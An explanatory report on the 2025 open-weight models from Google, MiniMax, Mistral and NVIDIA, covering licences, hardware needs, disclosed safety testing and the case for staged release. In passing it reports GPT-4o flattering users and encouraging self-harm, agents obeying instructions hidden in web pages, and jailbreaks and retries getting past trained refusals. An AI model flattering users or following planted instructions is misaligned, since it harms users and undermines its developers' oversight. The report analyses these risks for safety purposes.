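# Open-weight models from Mistral, Google, MiniMax and NVIDIA in 2025, and what their release means for safety oversight

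## Open weights and the four model families

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for the public to download. In 2025, four developers in three countries released open-weight language models. Google released Gemma 3 in March, and the Chinese startup MiniMax released M2 in October. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 3 in December, and the American chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano the same month. Anyone with a copy of one of these models can run it, alter it and share it without the developer knowing. Oversight of an AI system usually depends on the company that runs it, which can see requests, refuse them or shut the system off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this for the copies other people run, and it is not obvious who else can.

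### Weights, services and source code

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. In training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to improve the predictions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a fairly short program that sets out the order of the multiplications can run the model. But nobody can tell what the model knows or what it will refuse to do just by reading the file.

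Most people use models such as Google's Gemini through a service, which sends their text to the company's computers and returns an answer. The company can log the request, filter it, suspend the account or quickly replace the model. An open-weight model can instead run entirely on the user's own machine. Some models are available both ways. MiniMax offered M2 through its own paid platform (free for an introductory period) and also put the weights on Hugging Face, a website that stores models for download. MiniMax could therefore monitor people who used M2 through its platform, but not those who ran the downloaded weights on their own machines.

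In the strict sense, open-source AI means that the developer publishes the training data and the code that turned it into weights, as well as the weights themselves. The data and training code are the closest thing a trained model has to source code, which in ordinary software is what programmers write and edit to produce the running program. Someone who has only the weights can use and modify the model, but cannot see what went into it or recreate it from scratch.

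### Base models, instruction-tuned models and safeguards

Developers build a language model in two stages and often publish the result of each. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are also common in the training text. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's paper on the small models of the Mistral 3 family, describes this second stage in some detail. Mistral's engineers first trained the base model on curated examples of instructions and good responses. They then had the model write two answers to each prompt, had a separate model judge which answer people would prefer, and adjusted the weights to favour that answer.

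This second stage is usually also where a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists less harmful output among the aims of this stage, along with better mathematics, coding and instruction-following. A base model has not had this training, so it has not learned to refuse requests, although its developer may have removed some unsafe material from the pretraining text, as Google did. Google, Mistral and NVIDIA all published base versions alongside the instruction-tuned ones. MiniMax's model card for M2, the documentation page that accompanies the download, lists only the finished model.

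Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It changes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can do it, continuing from where the developer stopped. This matters for safeguards, the measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful help, because some of them, such as trained refusals, are in the weights. Others are external filters, separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) also announced such a filter, ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that labels images for dangerous content, sexual content and violence. It is a separate download, so anyone using Gemma can choose whether to add it.

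### Total and active parameters

Gemma 3 and the small Mistral models are dense, meaning they use every weight to process every token. M2, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano have a mixture-of-experts design, in which many of the layers contain a large number of small blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The size of these models is therefore given as two numbers, the total parameters and the active parameters used for any given token.

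M2's router picks 8 of 256 experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the model has 229.9 billion total parameters, of which 9.8 billion, or about 4.3%, are active. The active share is slightly higher than the share of experts picked, about 3.1%, because some parts of the network, such as the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, run every time.

The number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. All the experts have to be loaded because the model might use any of them for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier Mistral model that needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model but only as much calculation as one with 13 billion. M2 is more than eight times the size of the largest Gemma 3 but does only about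 a third as much calculation for each token.

### The four releases

The table sets the families side by side; B stands for billion parameters and M for million.

| Family | Release | Sizes | Versions | Training data published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 12 March 2025; extended later in the year | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B; later also 270M | Base and instruction-tuned | No; described by type | Gemma Terms of Use |
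| MiniMax M2 (MiniMax, China) | 27 October 2025 | 230B total, 10B active | Instruction-tuned | No; described in outline | "Open-source", in MiniMax's words |
| Mistral 3 (Mistral AI, France) | 2 December 2025 | Large 3: 675B total, 41B active; Ministral 3: 3B, 8B, 14B | Large 3: base and instruction-tuned; Ministral 3: base, instruction-tuned and reasoning | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA, US) | 15 December 2025 | About 30B total, 3B active | Base and instruction-tuned | Most of it | NVIDIA Open Model License |

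Gemma 3 is the oldest of the four by more than seven months, and Google kept adding to it. On 18 April, *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) announced compressed versions for consumer graphics cards. Google also later added a 270M model, which the March report does not cover. According to its model card, Google trained it on 6 trillion tokens of text, more than it used for the 4B model.

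The date for M2 comes from Caixin Global's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025), which set the release in the context of a price war among Chinese developers. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) covered Large 3 and nine small models, three versions of each of the three Ministral sizes. That makes ten models if one counts only the instruction-tuned version of Large 3. The reasoning versions, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, start from the base model and are trained separately. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives Nano's exact size as 31.6 billion total parameters, with 3.2 billion active.

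All four were strong models for their time, at least by the measures their developers chose to report. Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary score of 1338 on Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leader that week had 1412. MiniMax reported that M2 scored 61 on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 69 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and claimed first place among open models. Mistral reported that Large 3 ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, and second among those that were not reasoning models. Such rankings do not last, and by 19 June 2026 Gemma 3 27B was 157th on the same kind of leaderboard, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

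Google, MiniMax and NVIDIA have since introduced newer models. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). MiniMax had reached M2.7 by May and M3 by June, if a citation in *CHERRY* (2026), a paper on compact expert models, is right. NVIDIA described the larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in an April paper.

### What NVIDIA published besides weights

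Only NVIDIA released much of the data behind its model. Google's card for Gemma 3 lists the broad kinds of training material (web pages in more than 140 languages, code, mathematics and images) and the number of tokens used for each model size. MiniMax's paper, which came out about seven months after M2, lists web documents, academic literature, books, code and question-and-answer material, and reports that MiniMax gave code, mathematics and science more weight than they would naturally have. Neither Google nor MiniMax lets outsiders inspect any of these documents.

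NVIDIA put several training datasets on Hugging Face. The biggest holds 2.5 trillion tokens of English text derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Another has 428 billion tokens from web pages that contain code, and others are for the instruction-tuning stage. To create training data for its own open-weight models, NVIDIA used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rephrase web pages of medium-high quality. This produced 2.1 trillion of the new tokens.

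NVIDIA's claim, in a post for developers, that its training recipes allow "complete reproducibility" is too strong. In its report on Nano, NVIDIA refers to "most of the data", and in the family's white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it commits to releasing only the data it has the right to redistribute. The released data also differ slightly from the data used in training. NVIDIA's researchers noticed that adverts and everyday chatter, translated from other languages, had passed their quality filters. They cleaned the copy meant for publication, which removed about 10.6% of its tokens, but the model had already begun training on the uncleaned text. An outsider who wants to know whether a certain kind of document went into Nemotron can still search the released data, which is impossible for the other three families.

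### The quarrel over "open source"

MiniMax and Mistral both call their models open source. In their 2025 announcements, Google and NVIDIA used the term "open models" instead. NVIDIA, which has the best claim of the four to the label "open-source", used it only for its software libraries.

Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing" on the day Mistral 3 came out, writing on the website of the European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares models by how much their makers disclose. He argued that Mistral had published its weights but withheld its training data, while taking credit that belongs to projects that publish both. In his view, this draws attention away from smaller and more open efforts such as Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative. He found the decision to withhold the data especially jarring because Mistral had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter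 supporting open data.

He also made the practical claim that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". Taken literally, this goes too far, since anyone can download Large 3 and measure its performance on a task. But the tester can't establish whether the test questions were in the training text, in which case a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. The Gemma Team tried to remove test material from its training data, but warns that some risk of contamination always remains. Outsiders have to take that clean-up on trust. Compliance testing also depends on knowing the data, because running the model gives hints at best about whether a developer trained on copyrighted books or private records.

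In Mistral's defence, Apache 2.0 is a standard licence for open-source software, and it gives users of Large 3 the freedoms they would expect from such software. Users who want to build a product mainly need the weights, and very few could do anything with the training data anyway, since Mistral needed 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 processors to train the model.

Both sides have a point, because they care about different things. Published weights let people use and change a model, which is the source of most of the worry about misuse. Published training data let people check how the model was made, which safety researchers have reason to want. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for all four families, since it does not imply that the training data is available, and three of the developers never released theirs.

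### How much memory each model needs

Permission to run a model is of little use to someone whose computer can't hold it. The size of the file follows from simple arithmetic:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits. Rounding to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but usually lowers the model's quality. Google reduced this loss for Gemma 3 by training each model for around 5,000 additional steps to adapt it to the lower precision.

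At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 3 take up 675 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 338 gigabytes (GB). The weights of Gemma 3 27B take up 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 13.5 GB. The following figures all use the same formula.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
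| Ministral 3 14B | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | A mid-range gaming PC |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | A good personal computer |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 63 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | A good personal computer |
| MiniMax M2 | 460 GB | 230 GB | 115 GB | Two 80 GB data-centre processors |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1,350 GB | 675 GB | 338 GB | One server with eight such processors |

The NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory, according to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. Mistral Large 3 fits on such a server at 4 bits per parameter, with about 300 GB to spare, but is slightly too large at 8 bits. Mistral published a 4-bit version on the day of release and said that it runs on a single eight-H100 server.

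Actual files are slightly larger than the formula predicts. Google measured 14.1 GB for its most compact 4-bit version of Gemma 3 27B, and 15.3 GB for a version with a separate scaling factor for every 32 weights. Running the model takes more memory, because it stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. At about 32,000 tokens, these add 18.7 GB, bringing the most compact version to 32.8 GB. The consumer card that Yvinec and Culliton mention, NVIDIA's RTX 3090, has 24 GB. It can run the model, but a user who wants to process a whole book at once will need a card with more memory.

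### Who can run and modify them

A person with a gaming computer can run Gemma 3 27B or Nemotron 3 Nano at home, even offline. Nemotron should be much faster because it activates about an eighth as many parameters per token. M2 and Mistral Large 3 require a server, but many companies and university groups own or can rent one, and individuals can rent one from a cloud provider. People who don't want to handle the weights can use third-party hosts, which run the model for them. Mistral named several hosts for Large 3 on the day of its release, including Amazon and Microsoft.

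Modifying a model takes more computing resources than running it. The simplest form of fine-tuning stores which way to move each weight and how that weight has moved recently, so it needs several times the memory of the weights alone. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need much less. Farabet and Warkentin suggested a gaming graphics card as one option for fine-tuning Gemma 3. They counted more than 60,000 published variants of Gemma models in March 2025, and Google counted more than 100,000 a year later, so people are evidently modifying these models. Nobody can retrain Mistral Large 3 on a gaming card, because changing all of its weights takes several servers and people who know how to run them.

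These thresholds can also change. Mistral made the Ministral models from its own earlier 24-billion-parameter model by removing the layers and dimensions that contributed least and training what was left to imitate the original. The 14B model is over 40% smaller than the original and performs nearly as well. Mistral trained these models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. That is still far more than a hobbyist could manage, but a well-funded company could do the same to any model whose weights it has, and the smaller model would run on cheaper machines.

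A model's size matters for oversight mainly because it affects whether anyone else is involved in using the model. Someone who has downloaded Gemma 3 can run or retrain it on a home computer without needing another company. Most people would have to rent hardware to do the same with Mistral Large 3, and the rental firm would at least know that it has a customer.

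## How developers decide to publish weights, and what they disclosed

Unlike nearly all other ways of releasing a model, publishing its weights can't be undone. Google, MiniMax, Mistral and NVIDIA all published anyway, for both public-spirited and commercial reasons, and they differed widely in how much they disclosed about what they had checked first.

### Degrees of access

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of unsolved problems by 22 researchers from universities, companies and government institutes. It places release strategies on a range from fully closed to fully open. The main points on that range are listed below.

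| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Anything |
| Limited testing | Chosen testers send requests | End the test, change the model |
| Hosted service | Anyone with an account sends requests | Log, filter, suspend users, replace or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers train private copies on the developer's computers | All of the above, and inspect the customers' training data |
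| Gated download | People who meet a condition download the weights | Decide who gets the first copies |
| Open download | Anyone runs, changes and shares the weights | Publish a newer version and ask people to switch |

In the first four rows the weights stay on the developer's computers, and in the last two they leave.

Developers differ in how strictly they control downloads. Visitors to the Hugging Face page that carries Google's *Gemma 3 model card* must log in and accept the licence before they download the files, but they then get access immediately. Everyone who downloads from that page has agreed to Google's terms, but Google doesn't screen them, and people who get the files from someone else may never see the terms. NVIDIA restricts some of its data more tightly. For Nemotron 3 Nano, people can download a sample of the code, mathematics and multilingual training data without approval,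 but they need approval for the rest. The model card mentions no approval requirement for the weights.

Researchers have also looked for ways to give users only part of a model. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the model stops working if the developer withdraws its part. Exchanging data between the two parts for every token slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct or imitate the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet understands well how the difficulty of this attack depends on the model's size and the share that stays hidden. Hardware locking ties a model to approved secure chips. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a developer could distribute an encrypted model and keep the only means of preparing inputs for it. With existing software,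 this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the smallest Gemma 3 has 270 million.

A fine-tuning service is a more practical way to test an open release, because outsiders can modify the model while the developer watches. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer running such a test typically wouldn't want to restrict customers' training data. The aim is to see what people would do with the open model, including things the developer doesn't want them to do.

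### Why publication is final

Publishing a model's weights limits how a developer can fix it later. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down the download page and published a corrected version, but it couldn't have changed or withdrawn the copies people already had. Careful users would have switched to the corrected version, but people who liked the faulty behavior would have had reason to keep the old one.

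A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish the weights later, but it can't undo publication. Waiting therefore has some value even for a developer that thinks its model is probably safe. The drawback is that newer models quickly overtake older ones, as Gemma 3's fall down the leaderboard shows.

Permanence is also a large part of what users want from open weights. Google can't recall Gemma 3, so it can't raise the price of a copy someone already has or shut that copy down. A company can build a product on the model without worrying that the supplier will retire it, and a researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best then available. Making releases reversible would take away some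 of these benefits.

### The companies' reasons

NVIDIA has the clearest interest in publishing weights because it sells the processors that many developers use to train and run their models. It describes Nemotron 3 Nano as designed and optimised for its own hardware. Companies can download Nemotron's weights for free, but they need hardware to run them. This may also explain why NVIDIA published so much of its training data and code. Anyone who uses NVIDIA's methods will probably buy or rent more of its chips, whereas a firm that made its money by selling access to models would be helping its competitors by publishing its methods. Other companies' open models also create demand for NVIDIA's chips. Farabet and Warkentin mention that NVIDIA optimised Gemma 3 for its processors, from small boards for devices to its newest data-centre chips.

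Google presented Gemma as part of a "commitment to making useful AI technology accessible". Farabet and Warkentin reported more than 100 million downloads in Gemma's first year, and called Gemma 3 a further step towards "democratizing access to high-quality AI". In the same post, they direct readers to Google's paid cloud services for adapting and running the model, and say that Google offers academics $10,000 of Google Cloud credit per award. Developers who get used to Gemma are potential cloud customers, and some will later want a stronger model.

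Google kept its stronger models closed and gave away Gemma 3 27B, which would have been hard to sell next to Gemini. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma 3 27B scored 67.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, while the closed Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 79.1. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the scores were 10.0 and 44.3.

Mistral sells customisation and independence from foreign suppliers. Published weights make the promise of independence believable. A French ministry or a German bank that holds its own copy of Mistral Large 3 can keep running it if Mistral changes its prices, is sold or goes out of business, and it never has to send its documents to an American server. The weights also help Mistral sell customisation, since a customer can try the model on its own data before paying Mistral to adapt it.

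In M2's model card, MiniMax gives no explicit reason for publishing the weights. It presents M2 as a way to get frontier-style coding and agents "without frontier-scale costs", invites feedback from developers and researchers, and advertises its own agent product and paid platform. MiniMax is a startup in a price war, and it probably released the weights as advertising. Sceptical developers can use them to test the company's claims, and because M2 needs a server to run, many of those who are convinced will rent the model from MiniMax or another host.

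All four companies gain when more people adopt their models, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Casper and colleagues write that companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models, and that any such safeguard will withstand only a certain amount of tampering. Concern for their reputations does give companies some reason to prevent misuse. A serious attack carried out with Gemma would embarrass Google, and would probably hurt it more than a similar attack with M2 would hurt MiniMax, because Google has many other products to protect.

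### What Google tested

Google acknowledges in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that the "irreversible nature of weight releases requires rigorous risk assessment". It describes its assessment as "a streamlined set of evaluations".

In one part of its testing, Google measured how often Gemma 3 broke the company's content policies. These policies cover child sexual exploitation, harassment, the disclosure of dangerous personal information, instructions for harmful acts, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google generated a large number of adversarial requests and had human raters judge the answers. It describes the violation rate as "significantly low overall" but gives neither the rate nor the number of requests.

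The other part tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google added it because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics. Google wrote its own multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and used outside researchers' questions on chemical hazards. The report concludes that the models' knowledge in these areas is low, but again gives no score. In the launch post, Farabet and Warkentin made the stronger claim of "a low risk level". The result is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't pick the right answer from a list is unlikely to be much help to someone building a weapon. But without the scores, nobody outside Google can tell how close the result was or whether the next Gemma did worse.

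Google ran these tests on the instruction-tuned models. For the base models, which never learned to refuse, its main protection was filtering the training data. The report covers this in one sentence about "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining text and a brief mention of filters for unsafe and personal material. According to the card for the smallest model, *gemma 3 270m*, Google also filtered for child sexual abuse material at multiple stages of data preparation.

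Google was much more precise about privacy. To see whether Gemma 3 repeats its training data, its researchers gave the models 50 tokens from a training document and compared the next 50 they generated with the original. They counted a match as exact if every token agreed and as approximate if the two texts differed by no more than 10%. Gemma 3 memorised long passages at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models, although approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. An automated scan for personal information found none in the memorised text. Google described its method, but outsiders can't repeat the test without the training documents.

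In *Safer and Multimodal*, Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) reported F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms in one number, for Google's image filter, ShieldGemma 2. They used an internal benchmark and promised a technical report with outside benchmarks. The filter was therefore better documented than the refusals of the model it accompanied. Google's text filter dated from the previous generation of Gemma.

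### Testing a stronger model instead

Google justified the short list of tests by saying that thoroughly testing a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". If Gemini can't explain how to do something dangerous, a smaller model built from the same research presumably can't either. This approach saves a lot of work and is sensible for testing what a model knows.

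*Gemini 2.5* (2025), published four months after Gemma 3 came out, describes fuller testing by Google. The company ran its complete suite of dangerous-capability evaluations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside testers examined the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the internal multiple-choice tests, Google shuffled the order of the answers over 100 runs and reported the average score, so that a lucky guess or a bias toward option A would not distort the result. Google compares such results with its "critical capability levels". A model reaches the first level for these weapons if it can substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

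Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach that level. But Google found the model's technical answers accurate and detailed enough that they might lower some barriers for such a person. In cybersecurity, the model reached an alert threshold, which Google took as a sign that later models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future.

These results show that the rule of thumb, which infers a weaker model's safety from a stronger model's, works only while the stronger model passes. Once Gemini has a dangerous skill, its test results can't show that Gemma is safe, and Google has to test Gemma directly to find out how much of the skill it shares. The safety section of the Gemma 3 report describes no test of hacking ability. That was probably a reasonable risk for a 27-billion-parameter model in March 2025, but the same omission would be harder to defend with each later model.

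The rule also doesn't account for two differences: Google can correct Gemini after release but can't correct Gemma, and Gemma's users can train it further on any subject where Google found its knowledge lacking. A careful developer would therefore want a larger safety margin for the open model than for the closed one, even if the open model is weaker.

Google gave two more reasons for confidence. It had received no reports of malicious use of earlier Gemma models, though this is weak evidence because Google can't see how most people use them. It also argued that one more open model would make little difference because larger and more powerful ones were already available.

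### NVIDIA's account of refusal training

NVIDIA disclosed more about how it trained Nemotron 3 Nano to refuse unsafe requests than about how well that training worked. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the company's researchers collected unsafe prompts from four existing datasets. Two cover harmful content in general, and the others contain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. The researchers added safe prompts because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse too much. They then put the unsafe prompts inside templates that steer the response towards a suitable refusal. For prompts about self-harm, the template encourages the model to mention suicide-prevention helplines. A separate classifier filtered out unsafe responses before training.

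The responses came from other developers' models. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B among the systems that generated the safety data, so Nemotron's safety training relied partly on outputs from Chinese, American and French open-weight models. Training on other models' outputs can also pass on unwanted behavior. NVIDIA's researchers noticed that some of the models whose outputs they used occasionally supported particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. They searched for phrases such as "our nation" and "our party" and deleted every example that matched.

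NVIDIA's card for the model has 29 rows of benchmark scores, covering mathematics, coding, long documents and other skills, but none measures safety. The card refers readers to separate pages on safety and security, bias, explainability and privacy. It also includes a short analysis of bias in the training data, based on samples of 3,000 documents per dataset. Depending on the dataset, between 64% and 99% of samples did not explicitly mention demographic traits such as gender or ethnicity. Where the two large document collections did mention them, "male" appeared more often than "female", and "White" made up 43 to 44% of mentions of ethnicity. NVIDIA recommends that users run bias audits and correct the imbalance with further training.

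The card makes users responsible for much of the rest. NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and tells developers to check that the model suits their industry and to address unforeseen misuse. It advises them not to bypass the model's guardrails unless they replace them with something substantially similar. Conscientious companies will find this advice useful, but anyone who wants to remove the guardrails can ignore it.

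NVIDIA has published safety results before, in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which covers a much larger model. NVIDIA's researchers used AEGIS, a test covering 13 categories of risk, to compare the model's share of unsafe responses with that of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They also had people attack the model by hand. At several stages of development they scanned it with Garak, a program that automatically probes a model for weaknesses such as jailbreaks and leaks of training data. They summarised the scan as "nominal to good performance", which is as vague as Google's wording, but the AEGIS results gave readers a number they could compare with another model's.

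For the larger *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA described a more deliberate method of teaching refusals. Its researchers sorted sensitive requests into classes, each with its own kind of response, such as giving details of a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest. This should produce more sensible refusals than a blanket "no", but prospective users can't learn from the description how often the model gives the wrong kind of response.

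### Mistral and MiniMax

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page on the company's legal site, is mainly a table of dates. It lists the base and instruction-tuned versions with their release date and classifies each as a general-purpose AI model, a category in EU law. The documentation is a downloadable zip file. The table marks both versions as "active" and has a column for a retirement date. Mistral can stop offering Large 3 as a service, but this will not affect the copies other people run.

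M2's card gives 24 rows of benchmark results comparing it with up to seven other models, and long notes on how MiniMax ran the tests. None of the tests measures safety, and the card doesn't describe any refusal training. The omission stands out because MiniMax promotes M2 as an agent that plans and carries out long tasks using a command line, a web browser and other software. Such an agent can do damage even when the user means no harm, for example by deleting the wrong files or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. The only advice the card marks "important" is to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, because removing it hurts performance.

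The European Open Source AI Index assesses whether a developer provides a model card in a standard format, with details of the model's design, training and evaluation. The evaluation details could be coding scores, so a developer can publish a thorough card that explains how a model works but includes little about what harm it might do.

### How typical this was

Casper and colleagues also looked at what the makers of popular open-weight models had reported. Using Hugging Face's download statistics as of 15 October 2025, they picked the ten organisations with the most downloads of all time among those that had released a foundation model that year. (A foundation model is a general model that others can adapt.) They then took the most downloaded 2025 model from each, treating families with shared documentation as one. They read the technical reports and model cards for any mention of five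 kinds of safeguard:

- choosing or filtering training data for safety
- training the model to resist tampering
- testing the model after deliberate tampering
- staged release
- methods for tracing where a model came from and how it has changed

All but the first of these were almost entirely missing. OpenAI had published a separate paper on tampering tests of gpt-oss, but the other nine developers mentioned no such tests. No developer mentioned tamper-resistance training, staged release or tracing. Disclosure about training data was more mixed.

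| What the documents contain on training data and safety | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron Nano 2 (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep (LG), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai), LLaDA 8B (GSAI-ML) |

The survey covers Gemma 3 but only the predecessor of Nemotron 3 Nano. It could not have included MiniMax's M2, which was released twelve days after the cut-off, or Mistral 3, which was released in December. By the survey's standard, Nemotron 3 Nano would get at least the paragraph its predecessor got, and M2's card would get "no mention" in every column.

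Choosing models by downloads is a sensible way to measure what most users receive, but it can leave out a very capable model that few people can run. The survey also records how much a developer wrote, regardless of quality. Casper and colleagues say that the table is not a scorecard and that "no mention" does not imply that a developer did nothing. Some of the longer passages concern late-stage refusal training, which is easier to undo than leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. The survey excluded external filters such as ShieldGemma because users can leave them out.

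The paper gives three possible explanations for the gaps: developers aren't using these methods, they use them without reporting it, or effective methods don't exist yet. The last is quite plausible for tamper resistance, since researchers have had trouble making it work at all. It can't explain why developers report nothing about staged release, because any developer that runs its own service can already offer a model there for a few weeks before publishing the weights.

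### Mistral Large 4 and the value of a delay

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, with the weights due on 29 October. Until then, governments and security experts can test a less restricted version. By Mistral's own measurement, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests.

How much is a delay of 23 days worth? Suppose a model has a probability p of containing a serious fault, and the delay has a probability d of revealing the fault if it exists. Call the benefit of publishing B, the harm from publishing a faulty model H, and the cost of the delay c. Publishing at once is worth B − pH on average. A developer that waits, and cancels the release if it finds the fault, can expect (1 − pd)B − p(1 − d)H − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

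p × d × (H − B) > c

If there is a 1 in 50 chance of a serious fault and the preview would reveal half of such faults, the delay is worthwhile when the net harm it could prevent is more than 100 times the harm the delay causes. Waiting a few weeks would lose Mistral some publicity and perhaps some customers, while a large cyberattack can cost billions, so the case for waiting looks strong unless the preview would reveal almost no serious faults. But the share it would reveal depends heavily on the kind of fault.

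A public preview is good at catching problems that ordinary users run into, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which people noticed soon after the update. Previews also attract hobbyists who try to jailbreak every new model, and their successes will show Mistral where its refusals are weak. The less restricted version should be even more informative. Anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away, so the important question is what the model can do without them, which testers can't learn if it keeps refusing. Government experts may also know about attack methods and vulnerable systems that Mistral's staff don't.

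People who plan to misuse the model have no reason to reveal their plans during the preview, because they know they can get an unmonitored copy by waiting three weeks. Mistral will therefore learn little from its logs about how they would use it.

Some dangers will arise only after 29 October. Users will train the model on new data, combine it with other models and connect it to better agent software, and any of these changes can give it abilities that no version had during the tests. Even the less restricted version only approximates what a determined group could make from the weights with a few months and a good dataset. A longer preview would help testers find faults that take time to notice, but it would hardly help with abilities that people add later.

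The refusal rate has the same weakness, because it describes the model as Mistral made it. About 3.4% of malicious requests get through, and people who run the model on their own machines can try as often as they like, while someone who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request on a hosted service will probably lose their account. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of working, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests however the user words them and answer others readily, so the true figure could be much higher or lower for any particular request.

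The tests can also prevent harm only if Mistral is willing to act on them. If testers find a fault in the third week, Mistral will have little time to retrain a large model and test it again, and customers will already expect the weights on the announced date. Mistral would have to postpone the release or publish with a known problem. It could make postponing easier by stating in advance which findings would stop the release, and by publishing what the testers found.

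## What the licences allow and forbid

A developer that has published a model's weights can't control what people do with them, but it can set legal conditions in a licence, which lets people copy and use a work as long as they follow certain rules. Mistral and MiniMax released their 2025 models under short licences written for ordinary software, with no rule against harmful use. Google and NVIDIA wrote their own licences, which included rules against harmful use. By June 2026, both had switched to licences without such rules for their main new models.

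### Four sets of terms

Mistral chose Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work without paying Mistral. People who pass it on must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Mistral can't revoke this permission, although users who sue over patents in the work lose the patent rights that came with it. MiniMax calls M2's weights "open-source" in the text of the model card without naming a licence, but listings usually show M2 as an MIT release. The MIT licence is only a few sentences long and requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Neither licence restricts what people use the model for, so someone who uses Mistral Large 3 to write malware may well be committing a crime but isn't breaking the licence.

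Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, also let people use, modify and share Gemma 3 for free, but with more conditions. Users may not do anything with the model that is illegal or that the separate Gemma Prohibited Use Policy forbids. If they share Gemma or a modified version, they must provide a copy of the terms and include Google's use restrictions in their agreement with the recipient. Google counts running the model for other people over the internet as sharing it, so hosts must include the restrictions too. Google may end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete every copy of Gemma and every model they made from it.

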